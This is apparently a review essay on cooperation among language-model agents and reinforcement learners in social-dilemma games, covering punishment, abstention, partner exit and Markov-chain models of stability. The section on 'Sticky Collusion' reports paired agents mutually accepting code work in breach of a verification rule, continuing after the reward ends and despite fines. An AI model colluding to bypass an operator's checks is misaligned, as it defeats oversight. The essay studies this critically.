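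Teo's agents also answered the punishment question in free text. When his program could not find a number in an answer, it recorded that the agent had punished nobody, so the amounts of punishment he reports are minimums. Unreadable answers also make the slopes look flatter, though he argues that the slopes are less affected. If half of the answers were unreadable at random, a true slope of 0.6 would appear as 0.3. The near-zero slopes for two of the small models and the weak signs of retaliation could partly reflect this. Unreadable answers could not have turned a slope from negative to positive unless their frequency depended on how much the targets had contributed.

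### A model whose cooperation depends on punishment

The earliest positive result comes from models that are now outdated. In the most favourable early study, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes passed successful agents' strategies on to later generations. An option to punish improved the results of Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not those of Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o.

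A much larger effect appears in a newer model. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams. One copy headed an organisation and could hire up to eight others. All the copies received the same reward, based on the organisation's results on tasks such as building software or proving theorems. The training did not include social dilemmas. They saved versions of the model during training and tested each in a public goods game, with and without a punishment stage.

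| Training steps | Contribution without punishment | Contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49% | 94–97% |
| 100 | 81% | 94–97% |
| 150 | 31% | 94–97% |
| 200 | 51% | 94–97% |

Without punishment, every version of the model started generously, but cooperation broke down during the game in later versions. From training step 150 onwards, 71 per cent of runs ended with nobody contributing in the final round, compared with 23 per cent at step 100. This decline is much closer to human play than the flat or rising contributions of most small models. With a punishment stage, contributions stayed high throughout training, with no trend.

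Punishment therefore raised average contributions by 13 to 66 percentage points, depending on the version. It helped most when cooperation was weakest without it, which fits the evidence from humans. Training with a shared reward evidently doesn't remove the need for punishment, since the model's voluntary cooperation was no higher at step 200 than at step 50.

It is less clear how punishment achieved this. The description of the game doesn't include the fee or the loss, and Zarov and colleagues don't say how often agents punished. If contributions were high from the first round, there would have been few free-riders to fine, and the threat of punishment could have been enough. Or agents might have contributed because the punishment stage made them expect the others to contribute.

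A second game from the same study supports an explanation based on what agents expect of one another. Eight agents each chose between a safe payoff and a larger one that required at least six of them to take the risk. The share who took the risk fell from 98 to 56 per cent over training. The agents increasingly justified the safe choice by its certainty, but did not mention self-interest more often. Later versions of the model thus seem to expect less cooperation from others. A punishment stage would give an agent that expects to be the only contributor a reason to expect contributions from others. It could not have had this effect on the small Qwen models if their prompts left out the punishment stage.

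It's also possible that mentioning punishment raises contributions only because it implies that the model is supposed to contribute. If so, a punishment stage in which fines had no effect would raise them just as much. Zarov and colleagues did not test such a stage.

### Would agents choose to have punishment?

In these experiments, the researchers gave agents the option to punish. Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) asked in *Internal vs. External* whether groups would write punishment into their own rules. Six copies of GPT-OSS-120B played a public goods game for 40 rounds. Each agent received 10 tokens per round, and contributions were multiplied by 1.5. An agent could spend 1 to 3 tokens to punish another, and each token spent took 3 from the target. After every ten rounds, the poorest player was eliminated.

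Some groups had no rules. In others, the agents stopped every ten rounds to propose rules and vote on them. A third set received rules from an earlier evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote a list of rules, tested it in a simulated game and built on the versions that scored best.

The search produced three rules: contribute all 10 tokens, announce this, and spend 1 token to punish a player who gave less, up to 1 token per round. None of the deliberating groups adopted a rule requiring agents to pay to punish one another. They preferred minimum contributions, redistribution and penalties to be applied "automatically", although no program applied these penalties.

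Niranjani and colleagues conclude that self-governing groups are reluctant to punish their own members. They count 30 groups without such a rule, but only ten of these played the public goods game, and ten played a trading game that had no punishment option. With no cases in the ten public goods groups, the true rate could still be as high as about a quarter. Their breakdown covers only the rules that groups adopted, so we can't tell from it whether anyone proposed punishment and lost the vote. Since 29 of the 30 groups adopted some official penalty, the agents had no general objection to sanctions.

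The two methods also began with different information. The instructions for the search listed the punishment action, explained why players free-ride and identified full contribution as the best outcome for the group. The printed prompt for deliberating agents contained the current rules and a summary of results, but not the list of available actions. These agents had to think of punishment themselves unless they remembered it from earlier play. A fair comparison would give both methods the same description of the game.

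### Fines without rules, and rules without fines

The appendix to *Internal vs. External* defines conflict in the public goods game as the share of all tokens that agents spent on punishment, and reports zero conflict in every run. The other published figures contradict this.

The contradiction is easiest to see in an extra set of games with a multiplier of 1. Contributions then neither create nor destroy tokens, so a group's total earnings can fall only if agents punish one another. Yet the groups without rules ended with about 13 per cent fewer tokens than they had received. The study's overall score is half the group's productivity, plus 0.3 times the share of survivors, minus 0.2 times conflict. In the first of these runs, productivity was 0.643 and a third of the players survived, so the score should be about 0.4215 if there was no conflict, but the paper reports 0.416. Fines large enough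 to explain the missing tokens would lower the score by 0.005, which matches the difference.

The same method gives approximate figures for the main experiment, where the multiplier was 1.5.

| Source of the rules | Tokens contributed | Tokens spent on punishment per run | Earnings compared with no contributions or punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 12% | 45 | 4% lower |
| Written by the agents | 35% | 28 | 11% higher |
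| Found by the search | 98% | almost none | 49% higher |

Agents without rules did punish, but they lost more from punishment than they gained by contributing, so they ended up poorer than if they had done neither. The same happened to high-effort o3-mini in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. The GPT-OSS agents had another reason to punish, because the poorest player was eliminated and harming a rival could keep them in the game. It is therefore unclear how much of their punishment was meant to discourage free-riding.

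The groups with the evolved rules contributed almost everything and punished almost nobody. The punishment rule may have worked as a threat, or it may have had no effect, because the first rule already told agents to contribute all their tokens. Niranjani and colleagues did not test the rules without the punishment clause. The search did produce a punishment rule, as they report, but without that test this is weak evidence that punishment caused the improvement.

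Another of their tests suggests that the instruction to contribute produced most of the cooperation. They lowered the multiplier to 0.75, so that every contribution lost a quarter of its value, and kept the evolved rules unchanged. The agents still contributed nearly everything. Their groups scored 0.477, compared with 0.513 for groups without rules and 0.536 for groups that wrote their own. The agents were following an instruction that now harmed them all, and a punishment clause would only have made it harder for them to stop.

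### Why the results differ

| Study | Model | Fee and loss | Who decided to punish | Learning | Effect of punishment on contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Benchmarking large language model agent societies* | Small open models | 1 and 3 | Each agent | None | Lower in 4 of 9 models |
| Teo | Qwen 2.5, up to 32 billion parameters | 1 and 3 | Each agent | None | Slightly lower at every size |
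| Zarov and colleagues | Avalon-M1-Mini, 120 billion parameters | Not stated | Each agent | Earlier training on team tasks | 13 to 66 points higher |
| Niranjani and colleagues, no evolved rules | GPT-OSS-120B | 1 and 3 | Each agent | None | No comparison |
| Niranjani and colleagues, evolved rules | GPT-OSS-120B | 1 and 3 | A rule | Search before play | Not separated from the other rules |

The price of punishment probably doesn't explain the negative results. Every study that reports the price lets an agent spend 1 token to take 3 away from another agent, and *Corrupted by Reasoning* used the same price. At that price, punishment aimed at free-riders can easily make free-riding unprofitable.

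Model size is a more plausible explanation, since the model with the clear benefit is much larger than any in the two negative studies. Similarly, only the largest of Teo's models aimed punishment at low contributors. But GPT-OSS-120B is about as large as Avalon-M1-Mini, and its agents punished at a loss when they had no rules. The threat of elimination makes that comparison uncertain, so size could still matter.

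Training on a shared reward may have taught Avalon-M1-Mini to respond to the expectations of a group. If so, it learned this early, since the benefit was already large at step 50, the first version in the comparison, and didn't grow with further training. Testing the model before any of this training would show whether the training contributed at all.

Assigned strategies make punishment look more effective than it would be if agents chose freely. Instructing every agent to fine low contributors removes antisocial punishment and stops agents from leaving others to pay for the fining. But the evolved rules also included an instruction to contribute, which would have raised contributions without any fines.

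The last difference is what agents know when they decide how much to give. This alone could explain Teo's negative result, and it would be the easiest difference to test. Researchers could add two sentences to each contribution prompt, one announcing the punishment stage and one reporting any fines from the previous round.

A larger experiment could separate the other explanations. It would use the same prompts for Avalon-M1-Mini, GPT-OSS-120B and the largest Qwen 2.5 model, and eliminate nobody. Each group would include one scripted free-rider, so that even generous models had someone to punish. Separate groups would then play under five conditions:

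- There is no punishment stage.
- Agents can pay to punish, but they know that the target loses nothing.
- Agents can pay 1 token to take 3 from any other player.
- A program fines the lowest contributors, using the same total amount as the agents in the third condition.
- A program imposes the same total amount on players at random.

If contributions rise when a program fines low contributors but not when agents choose whom to punish, the agents respond to fines but pick the wrong targets. Designers could then leave punishment to the program. If contributions don't rise even when the program imposes the fines, the agents don't respond to the incentive, and better targeting won't help. If a punishment stage that does no harm raises contributions as much as a real one, agents are reacting to the mention of punishment rather than to the losses it causes.

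The experiment should also compare earnings, because contributions can rise while the group becomes poorer. In Teo's game, each player earns 12 more tokens per round when everyone contributes fully than when no one contributes. Each punishment point destroys 4 tokens in total, so a group that moves from no contributions to full contributions is still worse off if its members assign more than three points each per round.

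## Does the right to abstain rescue cooperation or empty the group?

Walking away from a free-rider destroys no tokens, unlike punishing one, but it takes a possible contributor out of the game. Suppose that two of the five players in the running example contribute and three abstain. The contribution rate among participants is 100 per cent, yet the five players earn a total of 7 units, compared with 10 if they all contributed, 5 if they all abstained and 0 if they all free-rode. We can therefore judge an exit option only if we know how many players stayed and what the whole group earned, including abstainers.

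### Three choices called opting out

A player who skips a round for a fixed payoff withdraws from both contributors and free-riders. This shrinks the group, which weakens the incentive to free-ride, as in the abstention cycle described earlier.

Leaving a partner targets one player, and its effect depends on whom that player meets next. Take a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, in which players leave anyone who defects and unattached players are paired at random. A defector then gets a new partner every round. If a share q of the unattached players cooperate, the defector averages 1 + 4q per round, while a player in a lasting cooperative pair gets 3. Defecting yields more once q exceeds one half. Leaving therefore deters defection only if most cooperators are already in stable pairs, where defectors can't reach them.

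In a network, a player can refuse one link and keep the rest, so free-riders no longer receive the same benefits as everyone else. *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks* (Russell, Nugent and Bara, 2026) models links whose strength equals the average cooperation of the two players. Two full cooperators have a link of strength 1, a cooperator and a defector have one of 0.5, and two defectors have none. A cooperator gives up c to give a neighbour b, and the strength of the link scales both amounts. If half of a large population cooperates, a cooperator averages b/2 − 3c/4 per member of the population and a defector b/4, so cooperators are ahead when b is more than three times c. In the simulations, adjustable links start to make a large difference at about that ratio. With equal links between everybody, defectors are ahead however large b is. The links in this model adjust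 automatically, so it describes the incentives but doesn't show whether agents would choose such links themselves.

### Students who could stay out

Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski tested the abstention cycle on 280 students in *Volunteering leads to rock-paper-scissors dynamics in a public goods game* (2003). Semmann's dissertation, *Human Cooperative Behavior* (2003), gives the details. The students played anonymously in 20 groups of 14 for 57 rounds, without knowing when the game would end. In each round, a computer picked six members of the group. Each could take €1.25 or join the game, and those who joined then chose whether to contribute €1.25. The multiplier was 3.6.

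For the first seven rounds, the screen showed false results that made one choice look the most popular. In round eight, students most often made the choice the theory predicts: abstaining after apparent free-riding, contributing after apparent abstention, and free-riding after apparent contribution. The screen showed true results for the next 50 rounds. When the most common choice changed, it shifted in the predicted direction significantly more often than in the opposite one. Students choosing at random would have produced shifts in both directions equally often, even if they favored free-riding, so this is good evidence of a cycle.

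About 33 per cent of choices were to abstain, compared with a predicted 42 per cent or more. Of the students who joined, 43 per cent contributed, slightly more than the predicted 38. Free-riders earned €1.46 per round on average and contributors €1.32. With a third of players abstaining, the payoff formula given earlier predicts a gap of about 14 cents, which matches what Semmann found. Smaller groups therefore changed earnings as the theory predicts, but too few students abstained to close the gap.

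Contributions still made up about 30 per cent of all choices in the final 30 rounds, but the average student earned only about €1.35 per round. A student who never joined would have earned €1.25, and full contribution by all six would have earned each €3.25, so the students gained only about 5 per cent of what cooperation could have added. No group played a compulsory version, so the claim that abstention kept contributions above their usual level rests on a comparison with other experiments.

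### Learners that can abstain

Reinforcement learners don't copy one another, so they might respond differently to the same option. In *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) placed 10,000 agents on a grid. Each agent started a game with its four nearest neighbours, and abstainers received 1 unit. An agent observed only whether its neighbours included more contributors than free-riders, fewer, or the same number. It kept a value for every choice in each of these three situations and updated these values with the Q-learning rule given earlier, using α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. It chose at random 1% of the time.

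| How agents choose | Can they abstain? | Multiplier above which contributors survive |
|---|---|---|
| Copying neighbours | No | 4.59 |
| Q-learning | No | 3.29 |
| Q-learning | Yes | 2.02 |

When the multiplier was below 2.02, abstainers dominated the grid. Between 2.13 and 2.50 they made up about half of it, and at higher multipliers contributors took over. Free-riders never made up more than about a fifth of the grid.

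A threshold near 2 makes sense because contributors who meet only one another earn r − 1 each, which exceeds the outside payoff of 1 once r is above 2. However, the payoff rule also makes contributing unusually safe. A contributor whose four neighbours all abstain still has its unit multiplied, so it earns 1.11 alone when r is 2.11. In Hauert and colleagues' model, a lone participant receives only the outside payoff. This difference may explain part of the drop from 3.29 to 2.02, so the threshold could be higher in a game that requires at least two participants.

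Whether abstention rescued cooperation depended on how the agents learned. The option to abstain supported contributions among patient learners. When agents forgot the past quickly or gave little weight to the future, contributors died out. Free-riders remained rare even then, because agents abstained instead, which emptied the groups.

Raising the multiplier didn't always increase contributions. Between 2.13 and 2.50, it reduced them and increased free-riding, while the share of abstainers hardly changed. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to agents wavering between free-riding and abstaining, which makes their neighbours' future moves harder to predict and long-term planning less useful.

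The waves that appear when players on a grid copy their neighbours also disappeared. Contributors and abstainers coexisted in fairly steady numbers, although individual agents kept changing their choices. In the example the paper analyses, the share of abstainers peaked only after about 10,000 rounds, so a language-model game of ten or twenty rounds would be far too short to show the same process, if it occurs in such games at all.

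### Learning when to leave a partner

In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), Q-learners chose partners for a prisoner's dilemma and came to cooperate. But they could pick any agent without its consent, and they knew every candidate's last action. Leung and Turrini (2024), in *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, gave agents much less control. Either member of a pair could end the partnership before a round, and the computer then paired all unattached agents at random. Leung and Turrini ran 20 simulations, each with 20 agents and 100,000 episodes of 20 rounds.

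When the computer reshuffled all pairs every round, defection quickly took over. When agents could leave their partners, nearly 80 per cent were cooperating by the end, and in longer simulations the rate levelled off at around 85 per cent. The agents learned to defect within the first 500 episodes. They then learned to stay with cooperators and leave defectors, and cooperation overtook defection only after about 20,000 episodes. Leaving a defector is easier to learn than cooperating because it carries little risk, whereas cooperating benefits an agent only if its partner reciprocates.

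Earlier researchers had forced agents to leave after every defection. Leung and Turrini also tested this rule, and cooperation grew faster but ended only slightly higher, at just over 80 per cent. The agents could therefore learn to cooperate almost as much without being forced to leave.

Leaving a partner isn't enough to deal with the last few defectors. If one of 20 agents defects and only its partner leaves, those two are the only unattached agents, so the computer pairs them again. The victim also has to stop cooperating, which may be why tit-for-tat became common among the agents too.

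The agents may also have had some information about reputation. In the published algorithm, each agent knows its partner's last move, even if a new partner made that move against someone else. But the paper describes tit-for-tat agents as taking revenge on their next partner for what the previous one did, which suggests they don't know the new partner's last move. If the algorithm is accurate, cooperation might be harder to reach among complete strangers. Leung and Turrini also warn that cooperation might not stabilise if agents explored differently.

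An agent that ended a partnership always received another partner, so no agent could leave the game. These simulations therefore show that leaving a partner can discipline defectors, but not whether agents with a safe outside payoff would have stayed in the game and learned to cooperate.

### Language models that leave or cut links

In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025), six copies of one language model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in two teams of three. A player could end a match after any round and move on to the next opponent. Each player had too few rounds to play every match to its full length, so leaving early saved rounds for later opponents.

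Tonini and Galke compared three kinds of tournament, running each kind five times per model. In the first, players faced everybody and each aimed for the highest personal score. In the second, they faced only the opposing team and aimed for the highest team score. The third combined the two. The table shows the share of cooperative moves.

| Model | Repeated play only | Team competition only | Both |
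|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen and Phi cooperated most in the combined tournament, mainly with their own teammates. We can learn something about teams from this, but almost nothing about exit, because players could leave in every tournament and Tonini and Galke don't report how often they did. Players had little to gain by leaving, since the next opponent was another copy of the same model. But they may have had a reason to exploit the option. In most of the tournaments, models cooperated more in the first round of a match than on average, so a player could defect against a new opponent and then leave. Running the same tournaments without exit would show whether the option raised or lowered cooperation.

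*Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2025) let eight agents change their links over 16 rounds. Each agent began with $1.00 and could pay 5 cents per neighbour to give every neighbour 10 cents. After each round, agents could drop a randomly chosen neighbour or add a randomly chosen stranger. The models were small versions of Mistral, Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Phi-3, most of them released before 2025. The paper averages its results over several runs but doesn't give the number.

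In groups of identical agents, Mistral agents always cooperated, and their networks became denser. Gemma agents cooperated 19 to 76 per cent of the time, depending on the starting network, and lost links over time. Refusing links can therefore thin out a group, but without a fixed network for comparison, we can't tell whether it also changed how much the remaining neighbours cooperated.

The starting networks also differed in both shape and density. In mixed groups, cooperation was 66 per cent on the network that began with 6.25 neighbours per agent and 76 per cent on the one that began with 2.5. Fardnia and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the sparser network's random structure. Cost is an equally plausible reason, because cooperating in the first round cost about 31 cents on the dense network and 13 cents on the sparse one. Agents who couldn't afford to cooperate had to defect, and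 an agent on the dense network who cooperated while its neighbours defected would run out of money after three rounds.

Telling agents to maximise their own wealth raised cooperation from 65 to 89 per cent, nearly as much as telling them to maximise society's wealth, which raised it to 93. Perhaps the agents realised that cooperation would earn them more links. But they might have cooperated just as much even if they couldn't change their links, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

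### A game with all four choices

No published experiment appears to let language models contribute, free-ride, punish and abstain for a fixed payoff in the same game. The agents in *Corrupted by Reasoning* could choose a group without sanctions, but they still had to play a public goods game there.

A suitable experiment could use the running example with its amounts multiplied by ten. Five copies of a model would each receive 20 tokens per round and could put 10 of them in a pot with a multiplier of 3. An abstainer would receive 10 tokens on top of the original 20, as would a lone participant. Participants could spend 1 token to take 3 from another participant, but abstainers could neither punish nor be punished, since the evolutionary models suggest that this restriction matters. The prompts would describe every option in neutral words and announce no last round. The experiment would compare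 four sets of rules: neither punishment nor abstention, punishment only, abstention only, and both. Under each set, every model would play in 20 groups for at least 50 rounds per group.

Further groups would play with abstention payoffs of −5 and 25 tokens. At 25, abstaining always earns the most, because even a lone free-rider among four contributors gains only 24. At −5, abstaining never earns more than free-riding if nobody can punish. An agent that abstains equally often at both payoffs is following a default. The three explanations predict different results.

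| Explanation | Abstention alone, paying 10 | Punishment and abstention | Abstention paying −5 or 25, no punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules decide | Contributors return whenever groups shrink; earnings stay near 10 | Most agents contribute and few fines are needed; earnings approach 20 | Almost nobody abstains at −5 and almost everybody does at 25, whatever the model |
| Each model has a habit | Each model plays much as it did without the option | Little further change | Each model abstains about equally often at both payoffs |
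| Stronger reasoning favours free-riding | Stronger models free-ride, then leave; earnings stay near 10 | Stronger models won't pay to punish, so groups still empty | Stronger models follow the payoffs most closely |

When abstention is the only addition, average earnings can't distinguish the first explanation from the third, since both predict about 10 tokens. Adding punishment distinguishes them more clearly. In the evolutionary account, punishers spread from groups that have emptied, so if contributions rise, the experimenters should check whether many agents abstained first. An immediate rise with almost no abstention would point to the threat of fines instead, in which case the groups with punishment but no exit would show the same rise.

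## Once a group has settled, does it stay there?

A run of 50 rounds can show whether a group has settled on contributing, punishing or staying out, but not how long that pattern would last. To estimate that, we need the probability that the group leaves the pattern in any given round. We can then use the Markov chains introduced earlier to predict where groups end up and how long they take to get there.

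### A chain with two ways to end

Suppose a group starts out mixed, with some members contributing and others not. In each round, it stays mixed with probability 0.8, turns cooperative with probability 0.15, or turns uncooperative with probability 0.05. Once it turns either way, it never changes again, so the cooperative and uncooperative states are both absorbing.

Let c be the probability that a mixed group ends up cooperative. The group either turns cooperative in the next round or stays mixed and faces the same chances again:

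c = 0.15 + 0.8 × c

This gives c = 0.15 / 0.2 = 0.75. We can find the mean wait, t, in the same way. One round always passes, and with probability 0.8 the group is then back where it started:

t = 1 + 0.8 × t

The mean wait is therefore 1 / 0.2, or five rounds, but 11 per cent of groups would still be mixed after ten rounds.

With more states, the same reasoning needs matrices. Let Q hold the probabilities of moving between the states that don't absorb, and let R hold the probabilities of moving from each of these to each absorbing state. Then

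N = (I − Q)⁻¹ and B = N × R

where I is the identity matrix. N equals I + Q + Q² + …, so its entries are the expected numbers of rounds that a group spends in each state before absorption. Each row of N adds up to the mean wait from one starting state, and B gives the probability of ending in each absorbing state. In the example, Q is 0.8 and R is (0.15, 0.05), so N is 5 and B is (0.75, 0.25).

Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty*, applied this formula to a population in which each agent always cooperates, always defects, or pays to learn the risk before deciding. A population of 30 has 496 possible mixtures of these strategies. The three mixtures in which everyone uses the same strategy are absorbing, so Q has a row for each of the other 493. Adding mutation left no absorbing states.

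The starting mix of strategies can determine which absorbing state, one it never leaves, a population reaches. *Markov Chains of Evolutionary Games with a Small Number of Players* (Kehagias, 2025) models a population in which each pair of players plays a 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma, and then one randomly chosen player adopts the strategy of a top earner. In a group of two defectors and one tit-for-tat player, the defectors earn 4,002 each and the tit-for-tat player earns 3,998, so the population ends up defecting. If the group instead starts with two tit-for-tat players and one defector, the tit-for-tat players earn 4,999 each and the defector earns 4,004, so tit-for-tat takes over.

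In that version, only uniform populations are absorbing states. Kehagias changed the rule by which players switch strategies and found many more. For example, if players switch only to a strategy that earns its users more, a mixture of tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators can never change, since both earn the same. Whether a state is absorbing therefore depends on the switching rule as well as the payoffs.

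Sometimes the experimenter's rules create an absorbing state directly. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) measures how long groups survive in a shared-resource game. The game counts as collapsed when the stock falls to a minimum or the first agent starves, and agents cannot reverse the collapse by showing restraint later.

### Cooperation that lasts but not for ever

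Suppose the first example is unchanged except that a cooperative group falls back to the mixed state with probability 0.01 per round. Its cooperation then survives 30 rounds with probability 0.99³⁰, or 0.74, and lasts 100 rounds on average. But the uncooperative state is now the only absorbing state, so every group eventually ends there.

According to the matrix formula, a group that starts out mixed spends an average of 20 rounds mixed and 300 rounds cooperative before it collapses for good. It typically loses and regains cooperation several times before then. The table compares the two versions for groups that start out mixed.

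| Share of groups that are cooperative | Cooperation never fails | Cooperation fails 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| After 30 rounds | 75% | 68% |
| After 1,000 rounds | 75% | 7% |
| In the long run | 75% | 0% |

A metastable state lasts a long time by the standards of the experiment but eventually ends. After 30 rounds, an experimenter with 20 groups would expect about 15 cooperative groups in the first version and 14 in the second, numbers so close that the experimenter could not tell which version was true.

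*Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (2026) uses the quasi-stationary distribution to separate the two kinds of state in simulations. This distribution describes only the populations that have not yet reached an absorbing state. In the example, about 95 per cent of the groups that have survived a long time are cooperative at any moment, and 0.24 per cent of the survivors collapse permanently in each round. Anyone who looked only at the survivors would see steady cooperation for as long as any group remained.

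Both versions assume that the probabilities depend only on the group's present state. That is doubtful for language models that read the whole history, because 50 rounds of cooperation might make a group harder to disrupt than five. We can keep this Markov assumption by including everything in the prompts in the state, but then the group never visits the same state twice. Experimenters therefore usually disturb a settled group and watch what happens.

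### Collusion after the reward stops

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested a form of cooperation that an operator would want to stop. Two agents each analyse a piece of code and then decide whether to accept the other's work. The rule allows an agent to accept only if it has seen the complete log of its partner's work. The logs run to thousands of characters and each message can hold only 200, so an agent that obeys the rule must always reject.

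The reward creates the opposite incentive. An agent earns 10 points if it correctly judges whether its partner's work is correct, and another 10 if its partner correctly judges its work. Two agents whose work is correct earn 20 points each if they both accept and nothing if they both reject. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive when both agents accept.

Once a pair had colluded twice, he saved its history and resumed it under different conditions, usually for five more episodes. Each condition started from the same 15 saved histories per model, so differences between conditions can't come from how the collusion began. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

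| Change to the saved pair | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; the reward continues | 78% | 100% | 97% |
| The reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stops and the agents know | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| The reward stops and one agent loses its memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The reward stops and both lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |
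| The reward continues and one agent loses its memory | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| The reward continues and both lose their memory | 12% | 79% | 16% |

Pairs usually kept colluding after the reward stopped, but pairs that had never received a reward did not collude in any of ten episodes. The same payoffs and rules can therefore produce opposite behaviour, depending on what happened earlier. This is called hysteresis, and it's a problem for any theory that predicts a group's end state from its current rules alone.

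Wiping one agent's memory ended the pair's collusion, but the other agent often continued to accept. With the reward off, the agent that kept its memory still accepted in 73 per cent of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99 per cent for DeepSeek and 56 per cent for Gemini, while the wiped agent always rejected. Wiping both agents' memories almost eliminated the old behaviour.

With the reward on, the fresh agent learned to accept, and collusion could return. Within five episodes, it had formed again in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs. When both agents were fresh, it formed in only 2 of 15 GPT-6-Luna runs and 4 of 15 Gemini runs. DeepSeek pairs colluded in every run whether one or both agents were fresh, so keeping the old partner made no visible difference for that model. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model.

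### Was it only inertia?

Language models often continue a pattern in their prompt, so the agents might have kept accepting because they had accepted before. To check this, Cahyono cut each history off just before the first episode in which both agents accepted, which left mostly rejections. He then changed the rule to allow verdicts based on a summary. Agents that were repeating their earlier verdicts would have kept rejecting, but at least 29 of the 30 first verdicts for each model were acceptances.

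The control is weakest for DeepSeek, whose shortened histories contained only about two rejections on average, compared with more than eight for Gemini. In a second test, Cahyono told colluding agents that complete logs could now get through, and secretly made one agent's work faulty. Its partner accepted the faulty work in none of 45 cases for GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek and in 2 of 45 for Gemini.

These tests rule out blind repetition, but not a milder kind of inertia. In both, the agents received a new rule or new evidence. When the reward stopped, they received neither, and were told in the notice that the verification rule was unchanged. They may have kept their established reading of the rule until someone gave them a reason to reconsider it.

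The game also gave the agents little reason to stop colluding. In a public goods game a member gains by breaking away, but here nobody gained by rejecting correct work. Cahyono fined agents 10 points for each acceptance without the log, but a pair with correct work still earned 10 points each by accepting, so both did better by carrying on than by rejecting. The fine alone left collusion at 66 per cent for GPT-6-Luna and near 100 per cent for the other two models. Adding a message that named the violation cut GPT-6-Luna's collusion to 19 per cent, but the other two stayed above 80 per cent.

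Persistence also depended on the task. In a small trial in which GPT-6-Luna searched databases instead of analysing code, collusion survived in 12 of 25 episodes when the reward ended without notice, but in only 1 of 25 when the end was announced. The main figures may also overstate persistence, because they come from pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes. Five episodes is also a short test. DeepSeek's collusion survived in 75 out of 75 episodes, but that is compatible with a failure rate of several per cent per episode, so we can't call it absorbing.

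### A forced betrayal and an apology

A reward that stops is a change in the rules. The other obvious shock is a partner who suddenly defects. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, forced one on a pair of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents in a market game. Each agent chose a quantity to produce, and its profit was

own quantity × (15 − both quantities added together)

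The two agents began by producing 5 units each, the one-round equilibrium, which earns each of them 25. By round five, both had reached 3.75 units, which earns each about 28.

In round six, the experimenters made one agent produce 5.625, the most profitable response to the other's 3.75. The second agent retaliated by raising its quantity to 5. Producing slightly more than its own best response reduced its profit by about 0.1 units and its partner's by 1.8. In round seven, the experimenters made the first agent produce only 2.5, which they treated as an apology, and the second returned to 3.75.

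Cooperation therefore recovered after a single costly concession. However, the study published only one trajectory, and the agents may have been following instructions in their prompt. The cooperative prompt printed for the study's other game tells agents to match a cooperative opponent and to punish one that exploits them. If the market prompt did the same, the test shows that Gemini can carry out a forgiving strategy, but not that it would choose one.

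Other agents might not recover so easily. Tewolde and colleagues report that models defected in 80 to 100 per cent of cases against a co-player who had defected in the previous round. Suppose two agents have just defected and each independently defects again with probability 0.8. Both will cooperate in the next round only 4 per cent of the time. If only one cooperates, the other's defection gives it a new reason to defect.

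An apology that gives up no payoff might work less well than the forced concession did. The design used in *From Apology to Action* (2026) could test this. The experimenters fix the previous outcome of a prisoner's dilemma, then observe whether an agent apologises, pays compensation and cooperates afterwards. Recording all three separately matters because an agent can apologise and pay compensation but still defect.

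### Broken trust

A settled group may also depend on its members not checking one another too closely. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, had three copies of a model and one scripted partner play a series of escape games. Each player knew one part of a four-part password and could pay a coin to check another part. An agent that submitted a wrong password died, but if nobody submitted a password, a random agent died. Chen treated fewer checks as a sign of trust and compared each model with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games.

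| Checks per game | No memory of earlier games | Partner always right | Partner wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The four larger models learned to check a reliable partner less. When the partner made one error at the start and then got ten games right, Gemini 3.1 Pro still checked about as often as if it had no memory. Opus and GPT-5.1 checked less than they would have without memory, but more than they did with a perfect partner. Sonnet's total number of checks was nearly the same as with a perfect partner.

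Chen made the partner fail in games four and five to break trust that had already formed. Over the games in which the partner was right, Opus averaged 2.5 checks per game and Sonnet 2.9. Both models checked more often than they did with a perfect partner but far less often than the versions without memory, so the failures undid only part of the trust.

Chen also concludes that failures close together sustain suspicion much longer than failures spread apart. When the partner failed in games one and two, Sonnet aimed 57 per cent of its checks at that partner, compared with 24 per cent when the failures came in games one and five. For Opus, the figures were 53 and 37 per cent. But each model made nearly the same total number of checks under both schedules.

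Each failure schedule had only ten runs per model, and the always-reliable condition had five. The scripted partner also made recovery easier than it might be in a real group, because it kept giving correct answers however suspicious the others became. A partner that reacted badly to the checks, or started checking in return, could have kept the suspicion going.

### Collapse near a known end

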